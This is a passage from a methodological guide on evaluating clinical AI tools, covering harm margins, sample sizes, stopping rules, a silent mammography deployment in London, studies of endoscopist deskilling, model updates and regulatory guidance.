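- One patient's assignment must not affect another's outcome. Shared staff and queues can break this assumption.

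In a shared workflow, the measure of use has to cover the whole team. Suppose the tool's average effect across all patients is 5 points. Physicians opened its output for 50% of patients, and nurses passed on its advice for another 30%. The tool reached 80% of patients, so the effect among them is 5 / 0.8, or about 6 points. Counting only physicians' clicks would give 5 / 0.5, or 10 points.

Even a correct estimate of the tool's effect doesn't show what would happen if the hospital made everyone use it. Clinicians who don't already use the tool might gain less because they distrust it, or because they had been skipping it for patients it couldn't help. The hospital could test this by randomising clinicians to get the tool with active support or the tool alone, then checking whether outcomes improve along with use.

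The same reasoning provides a rough check on TRICORDER. The practices with the device recorded 1,342 new diagnoses of heart failure. At a ratio of 0.94, they would have recorded about 1,430 without it. The upper limit of 1.02 allows for roughly 30 extra diagnoses from the 13,000 examinations. If the examined patients had average risk, doctors would have diagnosed about 27 of them without the device, and a ratio of 2.33 would mean about 35 extra diagnoses. If their risk was three times the average, the same ratio would mean over 100 extra diagnoses, which the randomised result makes unlikely. The device may still have helped some patients, but the true ratio is probably much closer to 1.28, the bottom of the published interval, than to 2.33.

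## Judging safety before and after adoption

A tool can raise a team's average accuracy and still make patients less safe. Suppose a hospital sees 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have a dangerous disease. Unaided, its clinicians catch 80 of the 100 and raise 990 false alarms. With the tool, they catch 76 and raise 495. The share of patients they classify correctly rises from 89.9% to 94.8%, because 495 fewer healthy patients get a false alarm and only 4 more sick patients are missed. If the disease is sepsis, few doctors would accept 4 more missed cases in return for 495 fewer false alarms.

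Some patients can be worse off even when sensitivity rises. Kelly and colleagues simulated British screening with an AI tool in place of one of the two readers. Before arbitration, the human and the AI flagged 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but they missed cancers in 40 women that the two humans had caught. Of those 40 cancers, 35 were invasive or high-grade. The net gain is large, although arbitration would remove much of it.

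### Harms to count separately

If a single score combines different harms, a drop in needless tests can offset a rise in missed cancers. Evaluators should therefore count each kind of harm separately and set a limit for each.

| Harm | What to count | How an average can hide it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed disease | Sick patients the team sent home, by severity | Extra mild cases found offset dangerous ones missed |
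| Needless tests | Healthy patients recalled, scanned or treated, and any complications | A small fall in specificity affects a great many people |
| Delay | Time to diagnosis for sick patients the tool did not flag | The typical wait falls while theirs grows |

Delay is the easiest harm to overlook. If a tool moves 90% of urgent scans to the front of a queue, they overtake the other 10% of urgent scans. The median urgent patient gets a faster diagnosis, but the patients the tool missed wait longer than they would have without it.

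### Choosing a non-inferiority margin

Kelly and colleagues compared the AI alone with the first human reader and allowed its sensitivity and specificity each to be up to 5 percentage points lower. They describe this margin as stringent by the standards of earlier breast screening research. It looks less stringent when converted to numbers of women, because it allows up to 5 more missed cancers per 100 women with cancer and up to 5 more false positives per 100 women without it.

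| | First reader | A 5-point loss would mean | Actual result for the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 43.7%, or about 870 of 2,001 cancers | 100 more cancers missed | 54.1% |
| Specificity | 95.2%, or about 5,500 false alarms | 5,700 more false alarms | 94.3% |

As in the NHS arbitration study, a 5-point margin was too wide for specificity, because false alarms could have doubled without exceeding it. The AI's specificity was well within the margin, but the AI still raised about 1,000 more false alarms than the first reader, an increase of nearly a fifth. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that specificity can hide differences like this.

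Evaluators should decide how many extra harmed patients a year they could defend to those patients, then convert that number into a margin in percentage points. They also need a reason to accept any loss, such as a large saving in readers' time where readers are scarce. A relative margin, like MASAI's 20% for interval cancers, makes it harder to overlook a large proportional rise in a rare harm.

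Strict margins are expensive. If the assisted and unaided teams are truly equal, a trial with 80% power and a two-sided 95% interval needs:

Patients with the disease per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / margin²

If sensitivity is 80%, a trial needs about 1,000 patients with the disease in each arm for a 5-point margin, and about 6,300 for a 2-point margin. If 1% of patients have the disease, each arm must enroll about 100,000 or 630,000 people, before any allowance for clustering. A study in which the same readers judge the same cases with and without the tool needs far fewer patients, but it can't measure delay or complications.

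### When no harm appears

If a harm affects a share p of patients, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three:

Upper 95% limit when there are no events ≈ 3 / n

A study of 3,000 patients with no serious harm is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 1,000. At a hospital that uses the tool on 60,000 patients a year, that rate would mean about 60 people seriously harmed each year. The rule also assumes that patients are independent and that staff would notice every event. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 2 in 1,000.

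"No safety signal" usually means that nobody saw a worrying pattern. Showing that a tool is equally safe requires a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out an unacceptable increase in harm. Suppose 3 of 3,000 patients suffer a serious harm in each arm of a trial. The two rates are identical, but the 95% interval for their ratio runs from about 0.2 to 5, so the tool might increase the risk fivefold. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per 1,000, a trial needs about 23,500 patients per arm. The Kenyan trial had fewer than 5,000 per arm, too few to detect such a rise reliably.

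The same problem affects checks on patient groups. Kelly and colleagues found two groups in which the AI failed the 5-point test for sensitivity. Among women of mixed ethnicity, the AI caught about one fewer cancer than the first reader, out of only 21. In one of ten bands of neighbourhood deprivation, the AI's sensitivity was 7 points higher than the reader's, but the interval ran from −10 to +24. Neither result shows whether the tool is safe for these women. Kelly and colleagues estimate that testing a group properly takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations.

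### Rules to fix in advance

A hospital that sets its limits after seeing the results can nearly always find a reason to accept those results. The following rules are an example for an imaging department, and the numbers would differ elsewhere.

| Rule | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Overall margin | The 95% intervals exclude a 2-point fall in sensitivity and 5 extra recalls per 1,000 patients |
| Practitioners made worse | No more than 10% lose over 3 points of accuracy |
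| Sites and patient groups | The same margins apply to each site, scanner type and major patient group, and the hospital lists any group too small to judge as unproven |
| Stopping | Staff switch the tool off after a serious injury to which it may have contributed, or when missed diagnoses reach a preset count |

The limit on practitioners uses the share-made-worse formula, but with a threshold of a 3-point loss instead of zero. Evaluators should also state how certain the estimate must be, for instance by requiring its upper confidence limit to be below 20%. A study with six readers will rarely meet this requirement. Evaluators should then test more readers rather than drop the rule, because without it the hospital would have no protection for the patients of readers who do worse.

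Checking more groups makes a false alarm more likely. If no group is harmed and each of 20 independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will appear to be harmed. When one group breaches the safety limit, evaluators should collect a larger sample from that group before drawing a conclusion, and pause use of the tool in the meantime if the apparent harm is severe enough.

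Stopping rules for common harms need to set the number of cases that triggers a stop. Suppose a hospital expects 2 serious missed diagnoses a month. If it stops using the tool after any month with 7 or more, it has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year. But if the tool doubles the true rate to 4 a month, the hospital will take about nine months on average to notice. Adding up cases over six months works better. The hospital would then expect 12, and stopping at 21 or more has about a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 76% chance of catching a doubling. The hospital should also name a person with the authority to switch the tool off when the limit is reached.

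### The silent deployment in London

Kelly and colleagues also ran their tool live at 12 London screening sites from two services between November 2023 and February 2024. The deployment was silent, like Penda's shadow mode, so it did not affect patients' care. The analysis covered 9,266 cases.

The researchers had set each service's threshold using older mammograms, mostly from 2016. After about two weeks, the tool was flagging far more women than the first human reader did, so they raised the thresholds.

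| | Flagged by the AI | Flagged by the first reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, adjusted threshold | 10% | 4.7% |

The target was for the AI to flag at most 2 percentage points more women than the first reader did. After the adjustment, service 1 narrowly met it, while service 2 was still more than 5 points above.

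The tool still ranked mammograms about as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both the old and the new data, but its scores had shifted relative to the threshold. Newer scanners probably contributed. In the older data, the tool had flagged 10.9% of women imaged on one manufacturer's newer model and 6.3% of those imaged on its older one. Human readers had also become less inclined to recall women, and the mix of patients had changed. A hospital that relied on the published AUC would have missed the problem, and if the tool had been in clinical use, it would have sent many more cases to arbitration.

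The study is good evidence for testing a tool silently at each site before anyone acts on its results, but weak evidence that the new thresholds were safe. Raising a threshold can make a tool miss more cancers, and only 73 women in the study had a cancer found at screening, so a sensitivity of 90% would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±7 percentage points. The researchers had to tune the tool by how many women it flagged, since nobody yet knew which unflagged women would develop cancer.

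Silent testing also can't show how clinicians respond to a tool, because they never see its output. After silent testing, a hospital can release the tool in phases, starting with a few clinicians or one site. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of medical device regulators, suggests phased releases across sites to find problems before full deployment. It also warns that over-reliance may develop over time and go undetected in early testing.

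### Monitoring a tool in use

A control chart plots a measure such as the weekly recall rate against its usual level, with limits three standard errors above and below it. For a service that screens 1,000 women a week and normally recalls 5%, the limits are about 2.9% and 7.1%. If a software change pushed the recall rate to 11%, the chart would show it within a week.

Control charts are much less useful for missed cancers. The same service might find 8 cancers a week, with limits from 0 to about 16, so even a week with no cancers would not set off an alarm. A cumulative sum chart adds up each week's shortfall. If detection fell by a fifth, the service would be about 42 cancers short after six months, roughly three times the variation expected by chance. Weekly figures vary more than these formulas assume, as Kelly and colleagues found in London, so a service should set its limits from its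 own past data.

Judging one reader is even harder. In Kelly and colleagues' data, about 1% of women had a cancer that was found at screening or diagnosed before the next screen, so a reader who sees 5,000 mammograms a year would see about 50 such cancers. If the reader flags 35 of them, sensitivity is 70%, with a 95% interval from 56% to 81%. If the reader flags 30 of 50 the next year, sensitivity appears to fall by 10 points, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a 29-point fall to a 9-point rise.

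The service would need about 350 cancers before the change and 350 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 70% to 60%. Each group represents seven years of this reader's work. The figures are also delayed, because interval cancers can take up to three years to appear.

A service can track an individual reader's recall rate much more closely. With 5,000 readings and a rate of 5%, the interval is only about ±0.6 percentage points. There is also plenty of data on reading times and overrides. These measures can show that a reader's behaviour has changed, but not by themselves whether the change is for better or worse, so a change is a reason to check the reader's accuracy on stored cases with known diagnoses.

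### Loss of unaided skill

Clinicians who rely on a tool may become worse at working without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that began using a polyp-detection tool in late 2021. Once the tool arrived, the date of the examination determined whether it was on or off. They compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before it arrived and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

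| | Examinations | Adenoma found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, tool off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, tool on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and reason for referral, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

The timing makes this hard to interpret. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 diagnostic examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. The later patients were slightly younger, and the reason for referral was unknown for 37% of all patients. The adjustment may not have removed every difference between the groups, and heavier workloads could also have affected detection. The review *Augmentation or erosion* adds seasonal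 variation and other trends over time as possible explanations.

The fall was also concentrated in a few people. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. If the women's rate had not changed, the overall fall would have been about 2 percentage points instead of 6. The statistical model gave each endoscopist a separate starting level but estimated one common change, so the interval around that change is probably too narrow. Regression to the mean may also have contributed, since rates fell most at the centres where they were initially highest. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, which matter more for cancer, hardly changed.

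The study drew several published replies. In a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that endoscopists may have shifted their attention to other parts of the task, such as inspecting more of the bowel. They see this as dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the tool is off or wrong. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov raise the problem of serrated polyps, some of which are hard to see. The study's main measure excluded one important type. Budzyń and colleagues agreed that the loss might be larger if the measure included these polyps, and described their study as hypothesis-generating rather than definitive.

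Later studies have not found the same decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre that had the tool in half of its rooms for three years. Detection without the tool did not fall, and endoscopists with already high detection rates continued to improve. But three years of ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill.

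*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without an AI tool, then with one, then without it again. It measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before | With the tool | After removal | Odds ratio, after versus before |
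| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

For the experienced group, the interval still includes a fall of about 5 points. The inexperienced group seems to have kept some of its improvement, but mostly because the endoscopists with higher rates did more of the final examinations. The adjusted odds ratio shows almost no change.

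Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested people after the tool had gone, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. That would be only partly reassuring, because a hospital that adopts a tool keeps using it, and so needs to know how well people who normally have help perform without it. Overall, the evidence for a lasting loss is weak, but a smaller loss during continued use is quite possible.

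### How lost skill distorts a comparison

In the Polish figures, the choice of baseline reverses the result. After the tool was introduced, detection on days with it was 2.9 points higher than on days without it, but 3.1 points lower than the original unaided rate. If the drop in unaided detection was a real loss of skill, it inflated the measured gain between days with and without the tool, in the same way as the carry-over described earlier.

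Comparing assisted work now with unaided work before adoption captures the effect of lost skill, but also every other change over the period. A parallel group that never gets the tool makes it possible to account for those other changes. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports a study in which the US Veterans Health Administration randomised the deployment of a polyp-detection tool. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities with the tool and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 without it. The difference between these changes is 4.9 percentage points.

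Budzyń and colleagues suggested that lost skill in the comparison groups might explain part of the benefit in earlier randomised trials. Lost skill can't explain this result, because the comparison facilities did not have the tool. But the study didn't measure how well the exposed endoscopists worked unaided, and the agency has since decided to buy the tool for all its facilities, so there will no longer be an unexposed group.

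Once every clinician has a tool, the most direct check is to have them periodically work without it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and scheduling practice with it switched off. The cases for unaided work should be chosen at random. The framework paper *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* proposes comparing later unaided performance on matched cases, because harder cases tend to attract more support.

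Such audits work better for departments than for individuals. Detecting a fall in adenoma detection from 28% to 22% takes about 800 unaided examinations before and 800 after, even without allowing for clustering. If the tool helps, some of those patients also lose its benefit. For stored images, a hospital can avoid that loss by using old cases. For live image reading, it can use the provisional judgments described earlier.

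### When the model changes

A result applies to one version of a tool at one threshold. In London, the same model flagged far fewer women at one service after the threshold changed.

A new version that catches more cancers overall can still miss some that the old version caught. Suppose the old version caught 80 of 100 cancers and the new one catches 84, including 10 that the old one missed, but misses 6 that the old one caught. Clinicians who have learned to trust the tool on the kind of cancer it now misses may be slow to notice the change. Earlier results on how often clinicians accept the tool's advice are also out of date, because the advice has changed.

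The hospital can limit the uncertainty by running both versions on the same cases without showing clinicians the results. If clinicians respond only to what the tool shows on the current case, and the output changes for 3% of patients with the disease, the team's sensitivity can change by at most 3 percentage points. The comparison must include the marks and any explanation as well as the yes-or-no answer. If many outputs change, the hospital should repeat the reader study, concentrating on cases where the versions disagree.

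Comparing each version only with the previous one is risky. If five successive updates each pass a test that allows a 2-point loss, the latest version could be 10 points worse than the original. Evaluators should therefore also compare each version with a fixed baseline, such as the first approved version.

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future changes and how the company will test them. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the company can then make those changes without the usual supplementary application, if the device remains safe and effective. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), a change outside the plan, or one that fails the plan's tests, needs a new submission. A hospital should ask for the test results whether or not a change needs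 a new submission, because a model that passes when tested alone may still change how a team performs.

### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask

Regulators now say that testing the tool alone is not enough. One of the ten principles in IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) is to assess the performance of the human-AI team in the setting where it will work. The assessment should consider users' skills, their understanding of the output and the potential for over-reliance. Other principles call for monitoring after deployment and telling users about updates.

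The FDA's *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* refers manufacturers to these principles. *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices*, which the British regulator MHRA wrote with the FDA and Health Canada, builds on the principle about the human-AI team. The 2026 IMDRF draft goes a little further, advising manufacturers of decision-support tools to consider studies that explicitly assess the team's performance and safety. It also lists "de-learning" of clinical knowledge among the risks.

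These documents give hospitals a good reason to ask a manufacturer for team results, but they do not set a margin, a minimum number of practitioners or a limit on how many of them may do worse. The principles are general, and according to its own text, the draft is neither regulation nor guidance.

British rules may become more demanding. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations to the government in September, and the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* lists continuous real-world monitoring among them. The government has promised a separate response.

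Two reporting guidelines cover what researchers should publish. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the standard checklist for randomised trials, asks them to state the version of the tool, the expertise its users needed and how its output contributed to decisions, and to analyse the tool's errors. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers small early studies in live care. It asks researchers to report how often users agreed with the tool, why they departed from its recommendations and how their performance changed as they learned. It also asks whether anyone modified the tool during the study and what errors and harms occurred.

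A study can meet every item on either checklist and still be too small to show that a tool is safe. Neither checklist specifically requires an estimate of how much the tool's effect varies between practitioners, so a report that follows either one could show an average gain and omit that a third of the clinicians performed worse with the tool. Researchers could add one figure showing the effect for each practitioner, with its confidence interval and number of patients.
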